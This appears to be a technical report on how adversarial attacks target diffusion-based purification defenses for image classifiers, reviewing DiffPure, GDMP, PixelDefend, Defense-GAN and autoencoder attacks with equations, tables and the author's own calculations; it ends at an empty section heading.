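# Attacks that target the purifier in diffusion-based adversarial defenses

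## What does a diffusion purifier do, and where can an attack aim?

Diffusion-based adversarial purification is a defense for image classifiers, the neural networks that assign labels to pictures. An attacker can often change a classifier's label by altering pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. A purifier is a generative model that rewrites every incoming image before classification to remove such alterations. A diffusion purifier uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which turns noise into a picture over many small denoising steps. The purifier adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, runs the denoising steps from there, and passes the result to the classifier.

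Defenders like diffusion purification because it doesn't require retraining the classifier or predicting the attack. Attackers have two main options. In an end-to-end attack, they treat the purifier and classifier as one function and maximize the classifier's loss. They can also use a purifier-targeted objective, which is a loss computed from the purifier's states, reconstruction or denoising error, either alone or added to the classifier's loss. Researchers who tried such objectives reported large gains over end-to-end attacks. Controlled comparisons published in 2025 then raised the question of whether those gains came from the new losses or from better gradients and sampling.

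### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ under some distance and that the classifier gives a label other than the true one. The difference $\delta = x' - x$ is the perturbation. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits its size, most often by capping the change to each pixel value, $\max_j |\delta_j| \le \epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 color images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means each red, green or blue value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

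Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the workhorse for finding such a perturbation. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{i} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(F(x^{i}), y)\right)$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label, $L$ the classification loss and $\eta$ a small step size. Each step moves every pixel value by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then clips any value that falls outside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found many distinct maxima with nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack with access only to gradients would do much better. Their targets were ordinary classifiers, which always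 return the same output for a given image and whose gradients take little compute. A diffusion purifier is random, and it may call a large network a hundred times per image.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the randomness. Write $P(x;\omega)$ for the purifier's output on input $x$ when its random draws are $\omega$. The attacker samples several draws and averages the gradients:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(F(P(x;\omega_k)), y\big)$$

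PGD then uses $g(x)$ in place of the single gradient. In the threat model of Athalye and colleagues, the attacker knows everything about the defense except the random draw it will make at test time, so averaging over the distribution of draws is the natural choice. This takes a lot of compute. A PGD run with 200 iterations and $K=20$, settings common in this literature, needs 4,000 purifications per image. At 100 denoising steps each, that is 400,000 forward passes through the denoising network, plus the backward passes.

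Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with a purifier that the attacker cannot usefully differentiate. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the purifier's Jacobian (the matrix of its partial derivatives) applied to the classifier's gradient at the purified image. BPDA runs the true purifier forward, then swaps in the Jacobian of a simpler function $Q$ on the way back:

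$$\nabla_x L\big(F(P(x)), y\big) \approx J_Q(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(F(z), y)\big|_{z=P(x)}$$

If $Q$ is the identity, the Jacobian disappears and the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at $P(x)$. This is reasonable when $P(x)\approx x$. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines how several purifiers change clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression stay near the identity, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. A failed BPDA attack on a diffusion purifier is therefore weak evidence that the defense is sound.

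### DiffPure, step by step

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which became the standard target for attacks. DiffPure takes a pre-trained diffusion model and an attacked image $x_a$, with pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1.

First comes the noising. A diffusion model defines a gradual process that shrinks the image a little and adds a little Gaussian noise at each moment, at a rate $\beta(t)$, for times $t$ from 0 to 1. DiffPure does not have to simulate this, because the state at any chosen time has a closed form:

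$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\bar\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The number $\bar\alpha$ is the share of the signal's variance that remains. The time $t^*$ is the diffusion length, that is, how far the purifier runs the noising process before it turns back.

Next the purifier goes from $t^*$ back to 0. The reverse process is a stochastic differential equation, which Nie and colleagues solve in small steps of length $\Delta = 0.001$. Written out, one step is

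$$x(t-\Delta) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\Delta\,\big[x(t) + 2\,s_\theta(x(t),t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z$$

The first term in the brackets undoes the shrinking, the middle term denoises the image, and the last term adds fresh noise $z$. The middle term uses the score network $s_\theta$, also called the denoiser, which estimates which direction in pixel space leads toward more probable images at the current noise level. For $t^*=0.1$, the purifier takes 100 such steps and calls the network at each one.

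Developers train the score network only on clean images. They add a known amount of noise to each image and train the network to predict that noise, minimizing $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$. The prediction $\varepsilon_\theta$ also gives the score, since $s_\theta = -\varepsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}$. Training involves neither the classifier nor any attack, so one purifier can serve many classifiers.

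The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together, as measured by KL divergence, as more noise is added. However, too much noise also erases the object in the image. In their experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $t^*$ increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell, peaking at a $t^*$ between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the type of attack.

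Finally, an ordinary classifier labels the purified image $\hat x(0)$. With $t^*=0.1$ and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues measured 89.02% accuracy on clean images and 70.64% robust accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly under attack) against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, at a budget of 8/255. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84% at the same budget, using PGD with EOT and a different gradient computation. The budget matters at least as much as the attack method. *TARO* (2026), which still uses DiffPure as a baseline, reports 0.0% for a DiffPure variant under a low-frequency attack. That attack uses a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a per-pixel limit, so its result is not directly comparable with the other two.

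### Guided purification

In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proposed GDMP, a relative of DiffPure. It uses a DDPM, a diffusion model with a fixed number of discrete steps, usually 1,000. Unlike DiffPure, it purifies several times in a row with a short diffusion length, on the theory that a later round may remove perturbation that an earlier one left, and it guides the denoising toward the input. At each step, it shifts the mean of the next state by $-s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} D(x_t, x_{a,t})$, where $x_{a,t}$ is the attacked image noised to the same level, $D$ is a distance such as mean squared error, $\Sigma$ is the step's variance and $s$ sets the strength. The attacked image is close to the clean one pixel by pixel, so guidance should preserve content, but too much would also restore the perturbation. Wang and colleagues used four rounds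 of 36 steps against attacks on the classifier alone and two rounds of 50 against BPDA with EOT. With four rounds, guidance raised robust accuracy from 88.74% to 90.10%, but the attacker in that test did not know that the purifier existed. According to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), Lee and Kim compared three types of guidance under attacks that used gradients through the whole defense and found GDMP most robust with no guidance.

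### Does the noise erase the perturbation?

Wang and colleagues explain their method by splitting the noised image into three parts, the scaled clean image, the scaled perturbation and the noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

They argue that with enough steps the noise will "submerge" the perturbation, leaving very little information about it in the noised image. The following calculation, by this report's author, shows where that argument goes wrong.

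Take the usual linear schedule, in which the noise added per step grows from a variance of 0.0001 at step 1 to 0.02 at step 1,000, and stop after 100 steps, which corresponds to $t^*=0.1$. Multiplying out the factors gives $\bar\alpha \approx 0.897$. About 90% of the signal variance is left, the image and the perturbation shrink by a factor of 0.947, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.103}\approx 0.32$. (As a check, the same formula gives noise variances of 0.012 at 30 steps and 0.604 at 300. Lee and Kim print 0.012 and 0.606.)

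A budget of 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale doubles to 16/255, or about 0.063, on the −1-to-1 scale. After the shrinking it is 0.059. The noise at any one pixel value is therefore more than five times as large as the perturbation, so one could tell almost nothing from that value alone about whether an attacker had changed it.

But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attacker can change every one by the full budget. The perturbation then has length $0.0627 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 3.48$, or 3.3 after shrinking. The noise is longer, about 18, but it spreads evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, so its standard deviation along any direction fixed in advance, including the perturbation's, is only 0.32. The perturbation therefore shifts the noised image by roughly ten standard deviations along its own direction. Someone who knew both the clean image and the perturbation could tell the noised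 clean image from the noised perturbed one practically every time.

Reducing that shift to one standard deviation would take about 500 of the 1,000 steps, and by then only about 8% of the image's own variance would remain. One of GDMP's 36-step rounds leaves the shift at about 27 standard deviations. These figures don't contradict Nie and colleagues' theorem. Distributions of images overlap much more than two copies of one image do, and a divergence that keeps falling can still be large when the purifier switches from adding noise to removing it.

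If anything erases the perturbation, it is the score network. A second theorem of Nie and colleagues bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. Its proof shows that, with the score network switched off, the reverse process would return the clean image plus noise and the perturbation at its original size. The bound keeps the perturbation's full length as its first term at every diffusion length, and it is tightest at $t^*=0$, where no purification takes place. The theorem limits how far purification can damage an image, but it does not establish that purification removes any of the perturbation.

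The score network removes much of the adversarial perturbation, at least when the attacker has ignored it. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack against the classifier alone, which reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. When they passed the same images through DiffPure, accuracy rose to 89.58%, about what DiffPure achieves on clean images. Denoising apparently removes perturbations built for the classifier alone, so an attacker has to look for ones that survive it.

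It is harder to say how many of those exist. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) studies an attacker who also knows the random draws, and concludes that diffusion purifiers mostly use randomness to evade the directions an attack would take and lack the ability to purify perturbations as such. An experiment by Nie and colleagues is consistent with this. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic equivalent built on the same diffusion model, robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives a slightly more favorable picture. Its response maps suggest that purification often weakens a perturbation by smoothing it into a consistent direction, though it rarely restores the response of the original image. The claim that purifiers lack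 the ability to purify seems too strong given the 89.58%, but randomness plausibly supplies a good part of the measured robustness.

### Scoring a defense that rolls dice

If randomness does that much of the work, the way an evaluator counts successes matters. The same attacked image may get the right label on one purification and the wrong label on the next. Evaluators use three rules:

- One run: purify each attacked image once and count the share that the classifier gets right. Lee and Kim do this and report the mean over five repetitions.
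- Worst case over $N$ runs: purify each attacked image $N$ times and count it as correct only if every run is correct.
- Majority vote: purify $N$ times, take the most frequent label, and count the image as correct if that label is right.

For an image on which a single purification fails with probability $p$, the expected score is $1-p$ under the one-run rule and $(1-p)^N$ under the worst-case rule. Under majority vote, the score is close to 1 if $p is well below one half, and close to 0 if $p$ is well above one half and the failed runs agree on one wrong label. Over a whole test set, the gap between the rules' scores depends on how the failures are distributed across images. The following example compares two invented purifiers and is again the author's own calculation, assuming independent runs.

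| Purifier under attack | One run | Worst case over 11 runs | Majority vote over 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every time on 30% of the images, never on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fails 30% of the time on every image | 70% | 2% | 92% |

The one-run rule cannot distinguish these two. The right number depends on the deployment. Worst-case accuracy suits a system where an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success. Majority-vote accuracy suits a defender who can run $N$ purifications per image. Comparing an attack's worst-case figure with a defense's one-run figure confuses the attack's strength with the number of tries, because worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise as $N$ grows.

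Purification is slow, so Nie and colleagues, like Lee and Kim, measure accuracy on only 512 test images. At 70% accuracy, sampling error alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points. The ±0.39 that Nie and colleagues report with their 70.64% describes variation between runs on the same images and does not include this sampling error.

### Where an attacker can attach a loss

The defense computes a series of intermediate quantities from an attacked image before it outputs a label. An attacker can compute a loss on any of these quantities and differentiate it with respect to the image's pixels. The choice of quantity affects what a high loss means and how many network calls the attacker must backpropagate through.

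- The classifier's output. The attacker maximizes $L(F(P(x_a)), y)$, where $L$ is cross-entropy or a margin between the true label's score and the best wrong one. This is the end-to-end attack, and its gradient crosses the classifier and every denoising step.
- The purified image $\hat x(0)$. The attacker pushes it away from the input, or toward an image of another class. The classifier drops out of the gradient but all the denoising steps stay in.
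- The intermediate states. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, attach their deviated-reconstruction loss here, which pushes each denoised state away from the noised state at the same time step. States early in the denoising lie only a few network calls from the input.
- The score network's prediction error. The attacker takes the training loss $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\,t)\rVert^2$ and maximizes it over the image, where training minimized it over the network's weights. One noise level needs one network call, with no chain of steps to differentiate through.
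- A latent code, if the purifier has one.

Only the first of these losses measures the attacker's goal, a wrong label. The others are proxies. A purifier can return a poor reconstruction of a cat that the classifier still labels "cat", and a denoiser can mispredict the noise at one step and recover over the next fifty. Proxies are useful mainly because the gradient follows a shorter path and has less opportunity to degrade. This makes them hard to evaluate when an attack introduces both a new loss and a new way of backpropagating. The attack may succeed because of either, and an experiment has to hold one fixed to tell which.

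DiffPure and GDMP do not have a latent code in the usual sense, because their intermediate states have as many dimensions as the image. Other generative models compress the image into a code and rebuild it from there. Nie and colleagues tested purifiers of this type on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, with a classifier that detects eyeglasses. One was a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder produces the code and whose decoder turns it back into an image. With the VAE purifying its inputs, the classifier was right on 99.43% of clean images but on none of those attacked using BPDA with EOT at a budget of 16/255.

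## How were earlier generative models pushed toward the wrong image?

Attacks on generative models predate DiffPure by several years, and the early ones did not involve defending a classifier. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes two people who save bandwidth by sharing a variational autoencoder. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker with a copy of the model puts a doctored picture of a kitten on a web page. When the sender passes it on, the receiver's decoder produces something else, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The attack succeeds if the reconstruction is wrong, regardless of how a classifier would label it.

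### Three losses for one autoencoder

Write $f_{\text{enc}}$ for the encoder and $f_{\text{dec}}$ for the decoder, so that the code is $z=f_{\text{enc}}(x)$ and the reconstruction is $\hat x=f_{\text{dec}}(z)$. Training a VAE minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big] + H[x,\hat x]$$

The first term keeps the distribution of codes the encoder assigns to an image, $q(z|x)$, close to a fixed prior $p(z)$. The second term is the cross-entropy between an image and its reconstruction. Kos and colleagues also attacked the VAE-GAN, which adds a discriminator network during training and produces sharper reconstructions. Most of their results come from that model.

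Their attacks all solve the same kind of problem. Starting from a source image $x$, the attacker looks for

$$x_a = \arg\min_{x'}\; \lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}(x')$$

There is no hard perturbation budget here. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of changing the image, and $\mathcal{L}$ is one of three losses:

- **Classifier attack.** The attacker freezes the generative model, trains a small classifier $C$ on its codes, and then minimizes the cross-entropy between $C(f_{\text{enc}}(x'))$ and the label they want.
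- **Training-loss attack.** The attacker picks a target image $x_{\text{tgt}}$, computes its reconstruction $\hat x_{\text{tgt}}$ once, and minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}$ with the reconstruction term changed to $H[\hat x_{\text{tgt}}, \hat x']$. The model's output should match the target's reconstruction instead of its own input.
- **Latent attack.** The attacker ignores the decoder and minimizes $\lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x_{\text{tgt}}) - f_{\text{enc}}(x')\rVert_2$, the distance between the two codes.

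Later attacks on diffusion purifiers reuse most of these ideas. The training-loss attack already pushes the generative model toward an image of another class, using a loss built from the model's training objective. The latent attack places its loss on an intermediate quantity, so the attacker needs to backpropagate only through the encoder.

### Which attack changed the picture?

Kos and colleagues used the datasets MNIST (28×28 grayscale handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, scaled to 64×64). To score an attack on digits automatically, they passed the attacked image through the model, encoded the reconstruction again, and applied $C$ to this second code. They measured how often the result was any wrong digit and, more strictly, how often it was the digit the attacker wanted.

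That second pass showed that the classifier attack often failed to produce the target digit. On MNIST, the attack cut the accuracy of $C$ on the attacked images to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and to 1.98% for the tenth. But when the target was a 4, none of the reconstructions came out as a 4, and when it was a 2, the strict success rate ranged from about 1% to 42%, depending on the source digit. Kos and colleagues suggest that $C$ sometimes assigns a confident label to codes far from anything in the training data, and the decoder can't build a plausible image from such a code. The attack had found errors in the small classifier, which are easier to find than errors in the generative model. On SVHN, they could not find any $\lambda$ that made the attack work.

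The latent attack did much better on MNIST. From every source digit, strict success was 100% for targets 0, 2 and 6, but 0% for target 8. Nearly all the reconstructions for target 8 still changed class, except those that started as zeros, which stayed zeros. The attack aimed at the latent code of a single randomly chosen 8, which probably decodes to something like a 0, so matching that code didn't produce an 8. When Kos and colleagues aimed at the average code of all the training 8s instead, strict success rose to between 12% and 100%.

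| Attack | Mean $L_2$ change, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 images, MNIST | Mean $L_2$ change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 images, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| Training loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

The training-loss attack is slow because every optimization step also has to run the decoder. Kos and colleagues found it about as effective as the latent attack on MNIST. One of their tables for the training-loss attack repeats the latent attack's percentages for all 90 source-target pairs. They call the match expected because the target images are the same, though a copying error seems likelier. Their other tables for the training-loss attack do show it changing most digits. On SVHN, the latent attack worked much better. Of 100 reconstructions aimed at zero, about 85 were convincing zeros under the latent attack and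 about 5 under the training-loss attack.

They conclude that the latent attack gives the most consistent results, which is fair for digits. On CelebA, where they had no classes to count and so judged by eye, they preferred the training-loss attack, which also needed the smaller perturbation. Even the SVHN gap is hard to attribute to the loss alone. Both attacks used $\lambda=10$, but a distance between codes and a cross-entropy over pixels have different scales, so the same $\lambda$ allows different amounts of perturbation. The latent attack changed the images by about 19% more. I doubt this explains a gap of 85 against 5, but they didn't hold the perturbation size fixed.

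The perturbations were also large. Assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, the latent attack's typical change on MNIST was about 27/255, well above the 8/255 that later work allows on CIFAR-10. Random noise of a similar size did not noticeably change the reconstructions, so size alone does not explain the attack's effect. Still, in a sample of 12 attacked SVHN images, Kos and colleagues thought 2 already looked like zeros before the model reconstructed them.

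Two of their failures are relevant to later attacks. An untargeted version of the latent attack, which pushed the code as far as possible from the original, usually produced nothing reasonable, because that distance can grow without limit and outweigh the penalty on visible change. A hard perturbation budget removes this problem, but a loss that only rewards distance from the original still doesn't let the attacker control where the image ends up. They also tried the training loss with a single gradient step and no target, which changed the class of 2 reconstructions out of 100 on the VAE-GAN and none on the VAE. The successful version used 1,000 optimization steps and a target, so it differed in both the objective and the optimizer.

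### What a compact code gives the attacker

The latent attack works well because the code is a bottleneck. On MNIST it has 50 numbers, against 784 pixels. Near the source image the encoder is roughly linear, $f_{\text{enc}}(x+\delta)\approx f_{\text{enc}}(x)+J\delta$, where $J$ is a 50×784 matrix. To reach the target's code, the attacker has to solve

$$J\delta = f_{\text{enc}}(x_{\text{tgt}}) - f_{\text{enc}}(x)$$

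which is 50 equations in 784 unknowns. Unless $J$ is degenerate, the solutions fill a space of 734 dimensions, and the attacker can pick the one that changes the image least. Once the codes match, the decoder has to return the target's reconstruction, because it never receives the original pixels. The encoder is also a single network pass, so the gradient is cheap and comparatively clean. The real encoder isn't linear and the smallest solution may still be visible, but the attacker has a lot of room. On SVHN the code is less compact, at 1,024 numbers for 3,072 pixel values, and the attack still worked.

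A diffusion purifier that works on pixels offers none of this. Under the same noise draw, two images share a noised state only if they are the same image, so an attacker who wants to match a target's state has to turn the input into the target. Whatever amplification there is must come from the score network, over the many calls that follow, with fresh noise at each. (Latent diffusion models, which denoise an encoder's output instead of pixels, bring the bottleneck back.)

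### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Kos and colleagues attacked a compression scheme. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), connects their attacks to defenses that use similar generative models to clean a classifier's inputs, and it warns against trusting these defenses naively. By then, two of the defenses had faced serious attacks.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, proposed what they called purification. They reasoned that adversarial examples lie where natural images are improbable, so the defense should look for a more probable image nearby:

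$$\max_{x^*}\; p(x^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x^*-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

The probability comes from a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Maximizing it exactly is intractable, so PixelDefend goes through the image value by value and picks the most probable value within $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the original. A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 of these choices, each depending on the previous ones. Song and colleagues thought an end-to-end attack was impractical because of the compute required and vanishing gradients.

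Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend without differentiating its purification procedure. They used BPDA, running the real defense on the forward pass and substituting the identity on the backward pass. This cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, at a budget where the claimed accuracy was 46%. The identity is a good substitute because PixelDefend by construction can't change any pixel value by more than $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$. When they used the identity on the forward pass too, the attack was completely ineffective. They used the ordinary classification loss throughout, since earlier attacks had lacked only a usable gradient.

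Defense-GAN held up better. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a generator $G$ that turns a short random code into an image. To purify $x$, they search for the code whose image is closest,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2$$

by gradient descent from several random starting codes, and pass $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. There is a compact code, but no encoder. Samangouei and colleagues considered this the main advantage over an earlier defense built on autoencoders, because an attacker would have to differentiate through the whole search. When they unrolled the search and attacked it that way, the attack fooled the defense on at most 30% of images, and on under 5% for the strongest model, even with no limit on the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues read those figures as broken gradients, since an attack without a limit should always succeed.

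They went around the search by optimizing over the code directly:

$$\min_z\; \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that is low when the classifier errs. Every candidate $G(z)$ is an image the generator can already produce, and a perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged. The gradient crosses $G$ only once. On MNIST this found adversarial examples for every image tried, with a mean distortion 1.46 times what the undefended classifier needed.

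The attack failed against the real Defense-GAN. Gradient descent doesn't find the closest code exactly, so the defense moves the attacked image away from where the attacker had placed it, which removes the adversarial effect. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, which left the defense with 55% accuracy. Of the seven defenses in their study that relied on obfuscated gradients (gradients that exist but don't help an attacker), Defense-GAN was the only one they broke just partially. Its remaining accuracy came from an imprecise search, which is a weak basis for a defense, and MNIST is an easy dataset. But the result shows that a compact code helps an attacker less when no differentiable encoder produces it.

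### The joint attacks on score-based purification

*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) describes a defense similar to the diffusion purifiers. The defense adds Gaussian noise to the input once, then follows a score network for a few deterministic steps, $x_t = x_{t-1}+\alpha_{t-1}s_\theta(x_{t-1})$, and averages the classifier's outputs over ten such runs. Like DiffPure, it works on pixels and has no latent code to attack.

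To test it, Yoon and colleagues designed two "joint attacks", which combine the classifier's gradient with a signal from the purifier. The update of the first one is

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^i+\eta\big[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sgn}\,s_\theta(x^i)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(F(x^i),y)\big]\Big)$$

with $\eta = 2/255$. The second replaces $s_\theta(x^i)$ with $P(x^i)-x^i$, the difference between the purified image and the input. Because the two signs have equal weight, they either add up to a full step or cancel. A pixel value moves only when the purifier and the classifier's gradient pull it the same way.

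The purifier's term points toward the purified image. In the first attack, that term is the score, so the attack searches for an image that is both misclassified and probable. The second attack can be read similarly. The gradient of $-\tfrac12\lVert P(x)-x\rVert^2$ is $(I-J_P)^{\top}(P(x)-x)$, where $J_P$ is the purifier's Jacobian, and this reduces to $P(x)-x$ if the attacker treats $P(x)$ as a constant. Both attacks therefore steer toward images that the purifier will leave nearly unchanged, as Yoon and colleagues intended, because an image with a small score changes little during purification. Athalye and colleagues had sought the same property when they searched among the generator's own outputs. DiffAttack later also combined a classifier term with a purifier term, but its deviated-reconstruction loss increases a discrepancy inside the purifier, whereas the joint attacks reduce one.

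The joint attacks achieved their own aim and did not raise the norm of the score. Most other attacks raised it enough that Yoon and colleagues proposed using it to detect adversarial images. But the joint attacks did not lower accuracy further than BPDA did. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with EOT in every case, accuracy was 70.01% under BPDA, 70.61% under the score version of the joint attack and 78.39% under the purified-image version. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added term, because the joint attacks as printed also use a worse gradient. They take the classifier's gradient at the attacked image, whereas BPDA takes it at the purified one.

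Another row of the same table suggests that the gradient limited the attacks. With the initial noise switched off, BPDA left accuracy at 76.87% and both joint attacks left it above 80%. SPSA, which estimates a direction by querying the whole defense at random nearby points instead of using gradients, lowered it to 47.6%. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating white-box ones as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. With the noise switched on, SPSA did worse than all the other attacks, and Yoon and colleagues counted the defense as robust.

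*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) overturned that conclusion. It points out that BPDA was unnecessary because the defense consists only of differentiable network passes, and it reports 33.7% robust accuracy under a stronger attack. Lee and Kim also used full gradients when they re-evaluated the defense, which was feasible because it takes at most eight purification steps.

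## Why does an end-to-end attack stall on a diffusion purifier?

Full gradients are harder to get when a purifier takes more steps. DiffPure takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10, and GDMP takes 144 in its four-round version. Early end-to-end attacks on these two purifiers left between 70% and 76% of images correctly classified. Later attacks with the same budget and classification loss lowered accuracy much further, so the early attacks were flawed.

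An end-to-end attack could stall for four reasons. The gradient that reaches the input may be too small. It may be wrong, in that it isn't the derivative of the defense. It may be right on average but very noisy. Or the attacker may run out of memory and fall back on an approximation, which also produces wrong gradients.

The cause of the stall matters for purifier-targeted objectives. A loss on the intermediate states shortens the gradient's path, which is a sensible remedy if long paths ruin gradients but unnecessary if the problem is in the attacker's code.

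### Can a gradient be too small for PGD?

For DiffPure, the gradient at the input is a product of Jacobians, one per denoising step:

$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\bar\alpha(t^*)}\;J_N^{\top}\cdots J_2^{\top}J_1^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(F(z),y), \qquad J_k=\big(1+\tfrac12\beta\Delta\big)I+\beta\Delta\,\frac{\partial s_\theta}{\partial x}$$

Here $z$ is the purified image, $J_1$ is the matrix for the last denoising step, and $J_N$ is the matrix for the first. A product of 100 matrices can shrink toward zero, as Song and colleagues expected for PixelDefend.

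PGD under a per-pixel budget uses only the sign of each gradient value, and $\mathrm{sgn}(cg)=\mathrm{sgn}(g)$ for any positive $c$. If the purifier shrank the whole gradient by a factor of a million, PGD would take the same steps. Rounding to zero is unlikely, since single-precision numbers go down to about $10^{-38}$. Small gradients can hurt PGD only if the shrinkage is uneven, or if noise or numerical error of a fixed size is much larger than the shrunken gradient.

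A simple case shows what uneven shrinkage looks like. (The calculation is the author's own.) Suppose that along some direction in pixel space, clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $v$. Write $a$ for the share of signal variance that remains after noising. The noised value $x_t$ has variance $av+1-a$, and the average clean value behind it is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0\,|\,x_t]=\frac{\sqrt a\,v}{av+1-a}\,x_t$$

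The random reverse process, run with the exact score, reproduces this average. A perturbation $\delta$ of the input adds $\sqrt a\,\delta$ to $x_t$, so it changes the purifier's output by

$$\frac{av}{av+1-a}\,\delta$$

With the deterministic reverse process, the fraction is the square root of this one, because that process simply rescales the noised distribution to the width of the clean one. For $a=0.90$, close to DiffPure's setting on CIFAR-10, the fractions are:

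| Variance $v$ of clean images in this direction | Fraction passed on, random reverse process | Fraction passed on, deterministic reverse process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Natural images vary a lot in their smooth, large-scale patterns and very little in fine pixel-to-pixel ones. In this model, then, the purifier leaves a smooth perturbation almost intact and removes about 99% of a fine-grained one. (The low-frequency attack in *TARO* fits this picture.)

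The same fractions multiply the gradient. In the low-variance directions, the gradient nearly vanishes. This small value is accurate, because perturbations in those directions hardly reach the classifier and a well-informed attacker should ignore them. In the high-variance directions, 90% of the gradient remains. The linear purifier therefore makes most directions nearly useless to the attacker, but it doesn't stall the attack in the rest.

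The formula doesn't include the number of denoising steps, so 10 steps shrink the gradient about as much as 100, as long as they are fine enough to follow the process. This is counterintuitive, since a longer chain of network calls might be expected to shrink the gradient more. It suggests that an attacker could get a decent gradient from a shorter chain.

The last column of the table may also help explain why robust accuracy fell so sharply when Nie and colleagues made the reverse process deterministic. Removing the randomness makes the attack easier, but in the linear case it also weakens the purifier, letting through about ten times as much of the perturbation in the direction with variance 0.001. Real images aren't Gaussian, though, and a trained score network can have much less orderly derivatives than the exact score.

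Direct measurements of the gradient's size are scarce. The best source is *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), which introduces DiffGrad, a software module that differentiates exactly through diffusion purifiers. *DiffBreak* reports that one small numerical fault changed DiffPure's gradient by $10^{-4}$, or $7.28\times10^{-5}$ relative to the gradient's length. Dividing the first number by the second gives a length of about 1.4, though it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2 because the first number is coarsely rounded. Spread over 3,072 pixel values, that is about 0.025 each. We can't tell how much the purifier shrank the gradient without knowing the length of the classifier's own gradient, but a gradient of this size after 100 denoising steps has not vanished.

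### How much does the noise hurt?

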